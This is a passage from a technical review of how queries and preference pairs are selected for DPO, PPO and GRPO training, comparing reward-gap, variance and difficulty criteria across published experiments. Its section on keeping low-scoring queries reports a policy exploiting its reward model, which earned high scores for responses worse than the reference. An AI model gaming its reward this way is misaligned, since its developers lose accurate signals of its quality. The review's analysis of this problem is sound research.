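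A reward model with high variance can still be a poor guide. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, so this didn't lead to a higher true reward. Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so a query's reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. They compare reward models on a fixed set of queries and don't test whether selecting high-variance queries helps.

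### The preference-variance theorem

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, adapt this argument to DPO and use it to select queries. For them, "Are you an AI assistant?" is a typical low-variance query, because the answers all amount to yes. "How to hack a computer?" is a high-variance one, because the policy may either refuse or comply. Their theorem states that

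‖∇L(x)‖ ≤ C · PVar(x)^(1/3),

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the DPO loss on query x, averaged over pairs of responses, and PVar(x) is the query's preference variance. C is 8β times the maximum response length times a limit on how strongly the network's outputs react to its parameters. The cube root makes the bound fall slowly, so halving the preference variance lowers it by only 21%.

The proof splits the pairs at a threshold c. A pair whose preference probability is within c of 0.5 nearly cancels out when it appears in both orders, so these pairs together contribute at most K·c, where K is half of C. By Chebyshev's inequality, the remaining pairs make up at most PVar/c² of the total and contribute at most K·PVar/c². The sum of the two limits is smallest at c = (2·PVar)^(1/3), where it is about 1.89K·PVar^(1/3), just under the stated bound.

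This cancellation happens only because the proof draws both responses from the policy and leaves out the label that DPO trains on. The theorem also computes preference variance from the policy's implicit rewards, which are the scaled log-ratios in the DPO loss. These are all zero at the start of training, so every query has zero preference variance and the theorem implies a zero gradient. But labelled pairs do have a gradient at that point, or DPO could never begin. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that every pair has the same weight at the first update, however far apart its ratings are.

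A similar bound does hold for labelled pairs if the labels are sampled from the reward model's preference probabilities. At the first update, the average gradient of a pair is then proportional to p − 0.5, and the query's gradient is at most K·√PVar, with preference variance computed from the reward model. But in most of their experiments, Guo and colleagues always mark the higher-scoring response as chosen, so a near-tie has as much weight at the start as a clear win.

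Their second theorem covers preference variance computed from a reward model, which is what they use in practice. It adds error terms inside the cube root, including twice the largest disagreement between the implicit reward and the reward model on any response. If the two differ by 1 on a single response, this term is 2, while preference variance is never above 0.25. Moving from the lowest to the highest possible preference variance would then raise the bound by only 4%. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect the method to work, and the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

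### Training on high-variance queries

Guo and colleagues sampled five responses to each query and scored them with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model. They then compared training on the half of the queries with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, and a random half. For each query, they used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

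| Policy and queries | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: top | Random | Bottom | Arena-Hard: top | Random | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 31.0 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 | 19.6 | 17.7 | 18.8 |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 | 20.4 | 18.0 | 16.7 |

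The tables have no error bars and don't mention repeated runs with different random seeds. The standard error is 1 to 2%, according to an appendix, so the 1.3-point lead for Llama on UltraFeedback could easily be chance. But the top half beat the random half in all eight comparisons, by an average of 1.9 points on AlpacaEval and 1.7 on Arena-Hard, and the pattern held when the team reduced β from 0.1 to 0.01. The comparisons aren't independent, because both benchmarks test the same trained models, but a small benefit seems likely.

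Queries with low preference variance are still useful. The Llama model scored 24.8 on AlpacaEval before training. Training on the half of UltraFeedback with the lowest preference variance raised its score by 10.0 points, compared with 11.4 for the top half.

Guo and colleagues also compared preference variance with the reward gap, using each to select half of the queries from HH-RLHF and WebGPT (questions that need facts from the web). Preference variance gave better results with all three sizes of reward model, by an average of 1.1 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval. In their table, the lead on AlpacaEval was largest with the middle-sized reward model, although they report that it widened with the smallest, which would suggest that preference variance is less affected by noisy rewards. On HH-RLHF, even the queries with the lowest preference variance gave better results than those with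 the largest reward gaps for two of the three reward models.

The most striking result comes from UltraFeedback's original preference pairs. Llama scored 34.3 on length-controlled AlpacaEval after training on the 10% of queries with the highest preference variance, and 32.5 after training on all of them. On Arena-Hard it scored 30.3 and 28.8, respectively. Since the responses in these pairs came from other models, this is a better test of whether the query itself has value. But there was no comparison with a random 10% of queries, which might have done just as well.

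*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) includes that control, a random subset, in similar experiments with another model. Training on a random 10% of the pairs gave an average length-controlled AlpacaEval score of 18.1 across four datasets, against 18.3 for the full data. On one dataset, the random subset scored 1.5 points higher than the full data. So if a selected tenth of the data beats the full set, that doesn't show that the selection rule is good.

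UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's scores, and Qi and colleagues list the dataset as synthetic. Guo and colleagues, however, describe the labels as human annotations and conclude that their method could reduce the cost of human labelling. They did not test whether selecting by preference variance works with human labels, which would probably contain a different kind of noise.

### From small gradients to low value

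The argument for selecting high-variance queries can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. If the responses to a query have similar rewards, its preference variance is low.
2. A query with low preference variance has a small gradient.
3. A query with a small gradient changes the policy little.
4. A query that changes the policy little has little value.
5. So a developer should select queries with high preference variance.

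Similar rewards give a low preference variance by definition, if "similar" means close on the reward model's own scale. The link from low preference variance to a small gradient is weaker, because the theorem leaves out labels. A small gradient means a small change at that training step, but the gradient may grow later. Razin and colleagues rule out rapid growth for reinforcement learning, but there is no equivalent result for DPO. The fourth premise is close to a definition, although a value near zero is still better than a negative one.

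The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true. They give a reason to drop low-variance queries when labels or compute are scarce, but they don't show that high-variance queries are useful, because a gradient can be small even when its upper bound is high.

A large gradient can also point the wrong way. For a small step, the change in the developer's metric is roughly proportional to the size of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction of improvement. An update of size 2 with a cosine of 0.8 contributes 1.6, while one of size 10 with a cosine of −0.1 contributes −1. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore selects pairs by the direction of the update instead of its size.

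The fragment "landlord deposit flat 14 months" could have a high preference variance because it is unclear. The policy might write a legal summary, a letter or an interest calculation, and the reward model might score one of them much higher even though the query doesn't show which the user wanted. RIP's second hypothesis describes this kind of query. An interest question that the policy sometimes gets wrong could have the same preference variance, but in that case the reward model's preference would be worth learning.

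### The case for small gaps

Qi and colleagues select preference pairs with small implicit reward gaps. They compute the implicit reward of each stored response using a DPO-trained model and the version from before DPO. They then keep the 10% of pairs where the chosen response has the smallest lead over the rejected one and train a different model on them. They argue that a pair's DPO gradient shrinks as its gap grows, so a model should learn more from pairs with small gaps.

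The argument has two problems. First, it applies to the model that computes the gaps, but the model being trained starts with a gap of zero on every pair. Pairs that are hard for one model may well be hard for another, though, and subsets chosen with three different selector models gave similar results. Second, the ranking uses signed gaps, so the top pairs are those where the selector ranks the *rejected* response higher. If the selector disagrees with at least 10% of the labels, the whole selection consists of such disagreements. That much disagreement seems plausible, since Djuhera and colleagues found that 20 to 30% of the pairs in popular datasets contradict a reward model's ranking. In some of these disagreements the selector is wrong and has something to learn, but in others the label is wrong.

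The selected pairs still gave slightly better chat results. Their length-controlled AlpacaEval score averaged 19.2 over the four datasets, compared with 18.1 for random pairs and 17.2 for SDPO, a method that favours large policy margins and low uncertainty in the reward model. When Qi and colleagues trained reward models instead, the small-gap pairs gave lower reasoning accuracy than random pairs on three of the four datasets, with 69.9% against 75.6% on one of them. Wrong labels may be part of the reason, although the team doesn't test this.

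### The case for large gaps

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues for selecting large reward gaps between responses because label errors are most common when two responses are nearly equal. If a labeller's estimate of the reward difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the labeller will pick the worse response 31% of the time when the true difference is 0.5, but only about 0.1% of the time when it is 3. Wrong labels cancel out part of what the model learns from correct ones, so its preferences end up too weak. Selecting large gaps removes many of these errors and also exaggerates the remaining preferences, which partly offsets this weakening.

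One method scores a pair of responses by combining the gap from a reward model with the implicit gap from a small policy trained on a sample of the data. A pair ranks high only if both gaps are large. Training on 10% of UltraFeedback chosen this way reportedly beats training on all of it by 3 to 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 across several models.

*eva* ("evolving alignment via asymmetric self-play"), a method from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, also favours large gaps but uses them to choose queries. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes two players, one that creates queries and one that answers them. The method samples several responses to each query and measures the query's informativeness as the best reward minus the worst. It then draws queries with probability proportional to this gap, has a model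 rewrite them into new ones, and trains on the best and worst responses to the new queries.

The team started with Gemma-2-9B-it, a model from Google, and trained it with DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback queries. It then ran a second round with different rules for choosing which queries to rewrite:

| Queries favoured in the second round | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6 | 55.0 |
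| Large reward gap | 60.1 | 55.4 |
| High average reward | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| None (uniform sampling) | 57.5 | 53.4 |
| High reward variance | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| Small reward gap | 52.3 | 53.8 |

On Arena-Hard, favouring queries with large gaps beat favouring those with small gaps by 7.8 points, a difference that is hard to attribute to the choice of test queries. The lead over uniform sampling is only 2.6 points, and with 500 test queries each score has a standard error of about 2.2. Favouring high reward variance did worse than uniform sampling, which is odd because queries with large gaps usually have high variance too. One possible reason is that variance grows with the square of the differences, so a query with three times the gap gets about nine times the weight, and a few extreme queries dominate. Results may also vary by several points between training runs, in which case the lead over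 uniform sampling is weak evidence that favouring large gaps helps.

Most of the improvement on Arena-Hard seems to come from new queries. A second round of training on 10,000 fresh UltraFeedback queries, not selected by gap, reached 59.8, while training on the selected large-gap queries without rewriting them reached only 55.3. Ye and colleagues therefore show that a large gap may be a good sign in a query to be rewritten, but they don't show that the query itself is good for training.

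### Which explanations fit

The methods differ in many ways that could explain the contradiction. Comparing their main experiments rules out some of them.

| Method | Favours | Policy | Queries | Source of rewards | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIP | Small gap | Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | WildChat | ArmoRM | Best and worst of 64 |
| Qi and colleagues | Small or negative gap | Llama 3.1-8B after *Tulu 3* fine-tuning | Four preference datasets | Implicit rewards of another model | Stored |
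| Guo and colleagues | High preference variance | Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct | UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena | Skywork | Best and worst of 5 |
| *eva* | Large gap | Gemma-2-9B-it | UltraFeedback | ArmoRM | Best and worst of several |
| Deng and colleagues | Two large gaps | Llama, Mistral and Qwen models | UltraFeedback and others | A reward model and a small policy | Mostly stored |

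Neither the policy nor the reward model alone can explain the conflict. RIP and preference variance led to opposite recommendations for the same Llama model, and RIP and *eva* conflict even though both used ArmoRM as the reward model.

The query pool is a more promising explanation, because a wide spread might mean an unclear query more often in a raw log than in a curated dataset, which would fit the harm RIP did on UltraFeedback. But the Chatbot Arena queries also come from real users, and high-variance queries beat random ones by more there (2.6 and 3.4 points) than on UltraFeedback (1.3 and 0.2 points).

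The pairing rule partly determines the gap. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) shows that picking the best of more responses widens every margin that a reward model learns. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of five responses differ by 2.3 standard deviations on average, and the best and worst of 64 by about 4.7. RIP's gap therefore depends much more on rare failures, while preference variance depends on how typical responses compare. A query could have a high preference variance and still have no terrible response among 64. Preference variance outperformed the reward gap in Guo and colleagues' experiments, which gives this explanation some support, but nobody has varied the number of responses while keeping everything else the same.

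RIP is also weaker evidence for preferring small gaps than its description suggests, because it works almost as well without the gap measure. Most of its benefit seems to come from requiring the worst response to be good, and a small gap often means that the worst response is nearly as good as the best. The papers that favour a wide spread don't check how good the rejected responses are, so they don't contradict that requirement. A developer could look for queries whose responses differ clearly but are all acceptable.

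The best-supported explanation for the rest of the conflict is that the word "gap" covers two different quantities. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that a reward model's gap is a target, while the policy's implicit gap measures how far training has already moved towards it. When DPO reaches its ideal solution, the two are equal. The policy still has a lot to learn from a pair with a target of 3 and a current gap of 0.2, but little from a pair with a target of 3 and a current gap of 2.8, or from one with a target of 0.3 and a current gap of 0.2. They therefore rank pairs by the size of the reward model's gap minus the size of the implicit gap. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two gaps on UltraFeedback, so a large reward-model gap and a small implicit gap could both be good signs.

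Ignoring the sign of each gap protects against some wrong labels. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the policy's gap was 5.5 in favor of the correct one. With the signs included, the two gaps differ by 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset average, so the pair looks extremely valuable. Without them, the difference is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Huang and colleagues report that, for both Llama 3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, training on the best 40% of pairs by their measure produced better models than training on the best 40% by either gap alone.

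But this doesn't explain why Deng and colleagues succeed with large implicit gaps and Qi and colleagues with small ones. Both train on 10% of UltraFeedback and test on AlpacaEval 2. Deng and colleagues report gains of 3 to 8 points over training on the full dataset, while Qi and colleagues report practically the same length-controlled score, 18.41 against 18.44. One difference is that Deng and colleagues compute implicit gaps with a small policy trained on a sample of the same dataset. A large gap may then mean that the label agrees with the rest of the data and is therefore probably correct. This explanation would fit *ξ-DPO* (2026), which treats small-gap pairs as informative only when their rankings are reliable.

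A compromise would be to avoid both ends of the range, as Zhang and colleagues do by keeping pairs with middling implicit margins. That would remove many wrong labels and many pairs the policy has already learned, but it doesn't explain why the other two teams report gains from opposite ends. Until someone compares small, middling and large gaps with the same policy, labels and number of pairs, a developer has no good reason to assume that choosing either small or large gaps will work on a new dataset.

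## How difficult a query is for the model

When a policy answers a clear query badly, the developer has to decide whether the policy can still learn from that query. Some researchers drop the queries that are hardest for the policy, while others keep those and drop most of the rest. They also measure difficulty in different ways, so one team may call a query hard when another would call it easy.

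### Three measures of difficulty

The mean reward is the average score that a reward model gives to several responses sampled from the policy. A low mean reward indicates a difficult query. The pass rate also measures difficulty, for queries whose answers an automatic checker can mark right or wrong. The third measure, validation loss, applies to a preference pair instead of a query. The developer trains a model with DPO on other pairs from the same dataset and then computes its loss on the pair in question. The loss is below 0.69 if the trained model favours the chosen response and above that if it favours the rejected one.

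The measures can disagree completely, as three invented queries show (rewards here run from 0 to 1):

| Query | Mean reward | Pass rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the interest owed on a deposit | 0.8 (easy) | 1 in 8 (hard) | 0.2 (easy) |
| Text the landlord in at most ten words | 0.2 (hard) | 8 in 8 (easy) | 0.2 (easy) |
| Write a polite email in under 150 words | 0.8 (easy) | 8 in 8 (easy) | 1.1 (hard) |

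The policy usually gets the interest wrong, but it explains its working fluently, and the reward model can't do the calculation. The text message always passes the word-count check, but this reward model scores longer answers higher. The stored pair for the email contains two good drafts. The labeller chose the more formal one, although most labels in the dataset favour informal writing.

Mean reward also has the zero-point problem described earlier, which could make one type of query look harder than another. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) give some evidence that this is not too serious in practice. They had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of 800 queries from UltraFeedback. GPT-4o's ratings and the mean reward put a query in the same quarter over 85% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Two reward models with different training data and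 loss functions also ranked the queries similarly, with a correlation of about 0.72.

Xiao and colleagues average over ten responses per query because the distribution of mean rewards hardly changed when they used twenty. In a footnote, they cite a Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value below 0.05 as support, but the test assumes that the two distributions are the same, so a low p-value is evidence that they differ. Ten responses may still be enough, because with more than 61,000 queries the test can detect differences too small to matter, and averages of twenty are bound to be slightly less spread out than averages of ten. It would be more useful to check whether two separate samples of ten responses rank the queries in the same order.

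### Training on the hardest queries

Xiao and colleagues ranked the UltraFeedback queries by mean reward and trained each policy with DPO on the hardest quarter. For comparison, they also trained each policy on an equal number of queries drawn at random from the other three quarters, using three different draws. They built each preference pair from the best and worst of five responses. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

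| Policy | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier queries (average of three draws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

For Tulu, even the worst of the three easier draws beat the hardest quarter by 3.9 points. For Llama, the difference was smaller than the spread among the three draws. Training on the hardest queries alone still raised Tulu's score by 6.1 points. But for both Tulu and Mistral, training on the full set gave slightly lower scores than training on the easier three quarters. The pairs that Zhang and colleagues dropped likewise helped when used alone but did slight harm when added to better pairs.

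The team suggests that a policy with enough capacity can handle hard queries. Capacity can't mean size here, because Tulu-3-8B-SFT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both come from the same 8-billion-parameter base model. The more obvious difference is that the Llama model had already had preference training and the Tulu model had not.

Xiao and colleagues also tried to make the hard queries more useful. Training Tulu on the full set gave a score of 34.4 in random order and 33.8 in order from easy to hard. They then improved the chosen responses for the hardest queries. Picking the best of twenty responses instead of five gave 33.6 and 33.2 in the two settings tested, and taking the chosen response from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave 34.4 and 26.1.

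They conclude that poor chosen responses are not the problem and that the limit is probably the policy's own capacity. The first conclusion fits the results, but the second doesn't follow, because they didn't change the rejected responses. In the RIP experiments, filtering by the reward of the worst response worked much better than filtering by the reward of the best. Queries with a low mean reward will often have very bad worst responses, so mean reward may partly be a proxy for the reward of the worst response. Training on the hardest queries with less extreme rejected responses would help show whether the limit comes from the policy's capacity or from very bad rejected responses.

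What did help was dropping most of the hard queries and training on the easiest 30%.

| Training queries | Tulu, AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4 | 38.8 | 29.2 | 21.2 |
| Random 30% | 33.5 | 34.1 | 27.9 | 20.2 |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9 | 40.1 | 31.4 | 23.1 |

For Tulu, the team tried keeping between 10% and 50% of the queries, and 30% gave the best AlpacaEval score, so the 38.9 is the best of several attempts. On Arena-Hard, which is a fairer test, the easiest 30% beat a random 30% by 6.0 points for Tulu and 2.9 for Mistral. They beat the full set by only 1.3 and 1.9 points, which could be due to chance with 500 test queries. The easier queries therefore do seem better than average, but it is less certain that training on them alone beats training on all the queries. The method cuts training by 70%, but it still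 requires generating and scoring ten responses to every query.

### Hard preference pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tested whether models agree on which preference pairs are hard. For each of 300 held-out pairs, they recorded the learned step, which is the point in DPO training after which the policy's implicit gap stays above 0.4. They ran this training 40 times, using four models and ten subsets of the training data for each, and the models learned the pairs in much the same order across runs.

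Finding the learned step requires testing the policy after every update, so the team uses validation loss instead. They split the dataset in half at random, train a model on each half, and score every pair with the model that was not trained on it. They do this three times and average the losses. This average correlates with the average learned step at 0.92 to 0.93. The method takes six training runs on half the data, equivalent to three on all of it, and every pair must be labeled first. It is therefore meant to improve the model rather than to save compute or labeling.

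The team trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, using ArmoRM as the judge. Win rates fell when training reached the hardest pairs, by a reported 9.4% on UltraFeedback. Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback in random order worked about as well as going from easy to hard, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

After training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B scored 27.1 on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 17.0 on Arena-Hard, compared with 15.1 and 10.4 after ordinary DPO. Llama-3-8B scored 24.9 and 24.1, compared with 18.2 and 15.9. These are large gains, but Gao and colleagues took the ordinary DPO results from an earlier paper, so part of the difference may come from the training settings. The table also has no result for training on a random half of the data.

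The strongest evidence that the right cut-off depends on the model comes from Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes. On the smaller dataset, performance peaked with the easiest 64% of the pairs for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. This is a better test of capacity than comparing Tulu with Llama, because the models belong to one family and each size was run ten times. The exact percentages are uncertain because the peaks come from curves fitted to ArmoRM's scores.

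A high validation loss could also mean that the label is wrong. To test this, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. This didn't prevent the drop in performance, so they infer that wrong labels are not the main cause. But reversing all of these labels also makes the correct ones wrong. If half of them were wrong to begin with, the reversal would leave the error rate unchanged. The test therefore rules out only that nearly all of the hard pairs have wrong labels.

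The team's examples suggest that difficult queries are a mixture of hard tasks and bad labels. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, the labels were correct but the tasks needed long addition or translation from Japanese to Filipino. Among the three pairs with the highest loss, the query in one is whether a statement about World Cup tickets follows from a short passage. The chosen response is a gushing paragraph that never picks one of the options, and the rejected response is "Yes."

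Validation loss depends only on the implicit gap, so pairs that are hard by this measure have a small or negative gap. Gao and colleagues therefore drop the kind of pair that Qi and colleagues keep, and their results agree with those of Deng and colleagues, who favour large gaps. The gap between a reward model's scores is a separate measure, and it varied little between easy, medium and hard pairs, as did response length.

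Leaving out hard pairs can also weaken particular skills. Mistral scored 40.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before preference training. It scored 30.4 after ordinary DPO, 28.6 when the team kept 60% of the pairs, and 14.5 when they kept only the easiest half. The team attributes the drop to mathematics being more common among the hard pairs, and to the model often writing correct answers in a conversational style that the scoring program did not accept.

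### Keeping the lowest-scoring queries

For reinforcement learning, a ByteDance team made the opposite recommendation in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The team started with one million queries and added five million more, mostly from open sources. After PPO training, their smaller model, with about 25 billion parameters, had the same overall test score, 37.7, with the original million queries as with all six million.

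To find out why, they looked at the rewards. Their main reward model compares the policy's response with a reference response and gives a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference is a known correct answer. For other tasks, a second reward model picks the best of several responses generated by the model before reinforcement learning. About 90% of the new queries scored above 0.5, so the policy usually seemed to beat the reference. But when the team read the responses, many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model overrated, and this overrating was more common at higher scores.

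The remedy, called Pre-PPO, keeps only the 10% of new queries with the lowest scores and adds them to the original million. It first normalizes the scores within each type of task, so that the selection doesn't favour types to which the reward model generally gives lower scores.

The main results combine Pre-PPO with a second change, which is to train on coding and mathematics first. One experiment on the larger model, with about 150 billion parameters, separates the two:

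| Training | Overall score, harder test set |
|---|---|
| Original million queries | 34.0 |
| With Pre-PPO | 35.1 |
| With Pre-PPO and early coding and mathematics | 35.4 |

So Pre-PPO accounts for 1.1 of the 1.4 points. Several of the gains listed for individual skills don't match the scores beside them, but the overall figures do. In a similar test on the smaller model, Pre-PPO made no difference for the first 2,000 steps. The baseline then levelled off, while the Pre-PPO model kept improving up to step 4,000, which fits the idea that low-scoring queries are harder to exploit.

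Shen and colleagues do not report adding a random 10% of the new queries, so the gain might come partly from adding a small number of new queries instead of five million. Keeping the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% gave worse results than keeping the lowest-scoring 10%, but this changes both the number of queries and their average score, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

The harm seems to come mainly from open-ended tasks. When the team put back the mathematics and logic queries that the filter had removed, overall performance rose slightly. They concluded that the damaging queries were the high-scoring ones in creative writing and role-play, where the reward model tended to reward large, obvious differences between responses. So a developer could reasonably apply this filter only to tasks without a known answer.

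### When a checker marks the answers

For queries with checkable answers, we can work out part of the effect of difficulty directly. With GRPO, as explained earlier, a group whose responses are all right or all wrong teaches the policy nothing. Suppose the policy answers a query correctly with probability p, and it generates G independent responses. The chance that all are correct is p^G, and the chance that all are wrong is (1 − p)^G. The probability that the group gives any signal is therefore

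U(p) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.832 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.337 | 0.560 | 0.962 |
| 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.149 | 0.474 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a query with a pass rate of 0.95 gives a signal as often as one with a pass rate of 0.05. With eight responses, any pass rate between 0.3 and 0.7 gives a signal at least 94% of the time, so avoiding the extremes is much more important than finding queries with a pass rate of exactly 0.5. The extremes are common, though. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) puts the share of groups without a signal at 44% when each group has eight responses.

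The strength of the signal depends on whether GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If it does, each advantage is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s, where s² = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²/(G − 1). The squared advantages then sum to G − 1 for every group that has a signal. The expected total for a query is therefore (G − 1)·U(p), as *ThinkPrior* (2026) points out, where U(p) is the probability that the group has a signal. Without the division, the expected total is (G − 1)·p(1 − p). With eight responses, a query with a pass rate of 0.5 gets 2.9 times as much weight as one with a pass rate of 0.05 if GRPO divides, and 5.3 times as much if it doesn't. Dividing therefore gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy queries. In a simulation reported in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, training with the division improved results on the hardest queries, while training without it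 stalled on them.

Giving more weight to hard queries isn't always good, because some correct answers are guesses. According to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), the only correct response in a group of sixteen gets an advantage of about 3.87, compared with 1 for a correct response in an evenly split group. Suppose a model can work out the answer to a multiple-choice question only 2% of the time and otherwise picks one of four options at random. More than nine out of ten of its correct answers are guesses, but its pass rate is about 27% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.25), which looks like a useful level of difficulty. Training then rewards whatever reasoning came before the correct guesses.

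The pass rate also measures only how well the policy does on a query now. Two queries may both have a pass rate of 0.1, but the policy might soon learn to solve one of them half the time and never improve on the other. *Where Groups Split* (2026) describes the pass rate as the right quantity for predicting whether a group gives a signal now, but a poor one for predicting how that will change.

### Dynamic sampling

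A developer can avoid groups without a signal by discarding them as they appear. *DAPO* (Qiying Yu, Zheng Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls this dynamic sampling. At each step, the policy generates sixteen responses to each query. The system discards every query whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and draws more queries until the batch is full. If 44% of groups have no signal, filling a batch takes about 1.8 times as many groups as the batch holds. The method needs no estimate of p in advance, but it spends compute on every query it discards.

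The team trained Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems. They added their changes to GRPO one at a time. Dynamic sampling came last and raised the score from 42 to 50. They report that it hardly affected total training time, because the slowest responses take up most of each step and the policy needed fewer steps. The test is small, and the gain might have been different if they had added dynamic sampling first. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports instead that dynamic sampling held back accuracy after about 75 steps and substantially increased the computation needed.

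With a fixed group size, dynamic sampling also shifts training away from hard queries. With eight responses per group, it discards about two-thirds of the groups for a query with a pass rate of 0.05, because every response in them is wrong. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes the method for this and gives hard queries more responses instead. With 64 responses, the same query has a 96% chance of giving a signal. But the same compute would cover eight such queries with eight responses each, and on average about 2.7 of them would give a signal. Larger groups therefore make sense mainly when particular hard queries matter or when queries are scarce. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but increases the advantage of rare correct responses, which would also increase the weight of lucky guesses.

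### Why the best difficulty changes

Part of the conflict between dropping hard queries and keeping them may come from measuring difficulty differently. Xiao and colleagues use the reward, while Shen and colleagues score each response against a reference for the same query. Suppose a query asks for a translation into Filipino, and the policy is bad at Filipino, so its translations earn very low rewards. The reference translation comes from an earlier version of the same model, so it is bad too. If the policy does slightly better than the reference, the query is among the hardest by mean reward but among the easier by relative score. Neither team computed both scores for the same queries, so nobody knows how often this happens.

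The training algorithm should also matter. With DPO, a query that the policy always answers badly still produces a preference pair, and at the first update that pair has as much weight as any other. With GRPO and a reliable checker, the same query wastes compute but doesn't push the policy in any direction. This difference follows from the formulas, but none of these teams trained one policy on the same queries with both DPO and reinforcement learning. Both teams that recommend dropping hard examples tested only DPO.

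Shen and colleagues' experiments test the effect of the reward source more directly. Test scores rose throughout training on tasks with automatic checkers, until about step 2,800 on tasks where the reward model had a correct answer for comparison, and until about step 2,100 on tasks where it had none. The tasks also differed in subject, so the reward source may not be the only cause. Using a learned reward model is not a sufficient reason to prefer low-scoring queries, because Xiao and colleagues also used one and found that high-scoring queries worked best. A plausible explanation for the difference is that choosing the best of five responses gives a policy much less opportunity to exploit a reward model than thousands of PPO steps do, but neither study tests this.

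U(p) also stops being useful when the reward comes from a learned model, because two scores are almost never exactly equal. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a group with scores between 0.501 and 0.503 gets as much total weight as one with scores between 0 and 1. Differences that small may be mostly noise, so a query with nonzero advantages isn't necessarily useful for training.

The effect of model strength has the best support, at least for DPO, where the Qwen experiments changed little besides model size. With a checker, the effect follows from the arithmetic, since a stronger policy has higher pass rates and needs harder queries to get a signal. *DAPO* reports this within a single run, where the share of queries that the policy always answered correctly kept growing. The evidence is weaker for PPO with a learned reward model. Shen and colleagues selected queries with their smaller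 model and reused the selection for the larger one, so their results don't show whether a stronger model would do better with a different cut-off.

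## What a preference label on a query would teach

Pass rates and mean rewards measure how well the policy answers a query. When people supply the labels, a developer also needs to know how much a new label would add to the earlier ones. Active learning ranks queries by this quantity. The developer trains a reward model on the labels collected so far, estimates the model's uncertainty about each unlabelled pair of responses, sends the most uncertain pairs to labellers, retrains the model and repeats.

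### Uncertainty that labels can remove

A reward model may give each of two responses a 50% chance of being preferred either because it lacks information or because people disagree. Suppose a tenant asks how many days a landlord has to return a deposit, in a country whose law never came up in the training data, and the two responses give different numbers. A few labels would settle this query. Now suppose another tenant asks whether it is wrong to report a neighbour who sublets against the rules, and people divide evenly between a response that favours reporting and one that advises against it. People would still disagree about this query however many labels were collected.

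To tell these cases apart, a developer can train an ensemble, which is several reward models fitted separately to the same labels. Say half the models give the first deposit response a probability of 0.95 and the other half give it 0.05, while every model gives 0.5 for the neighbour. A criterion called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) scores each pair as

U = H(average of pᵢ) − average of H(pᵢ), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

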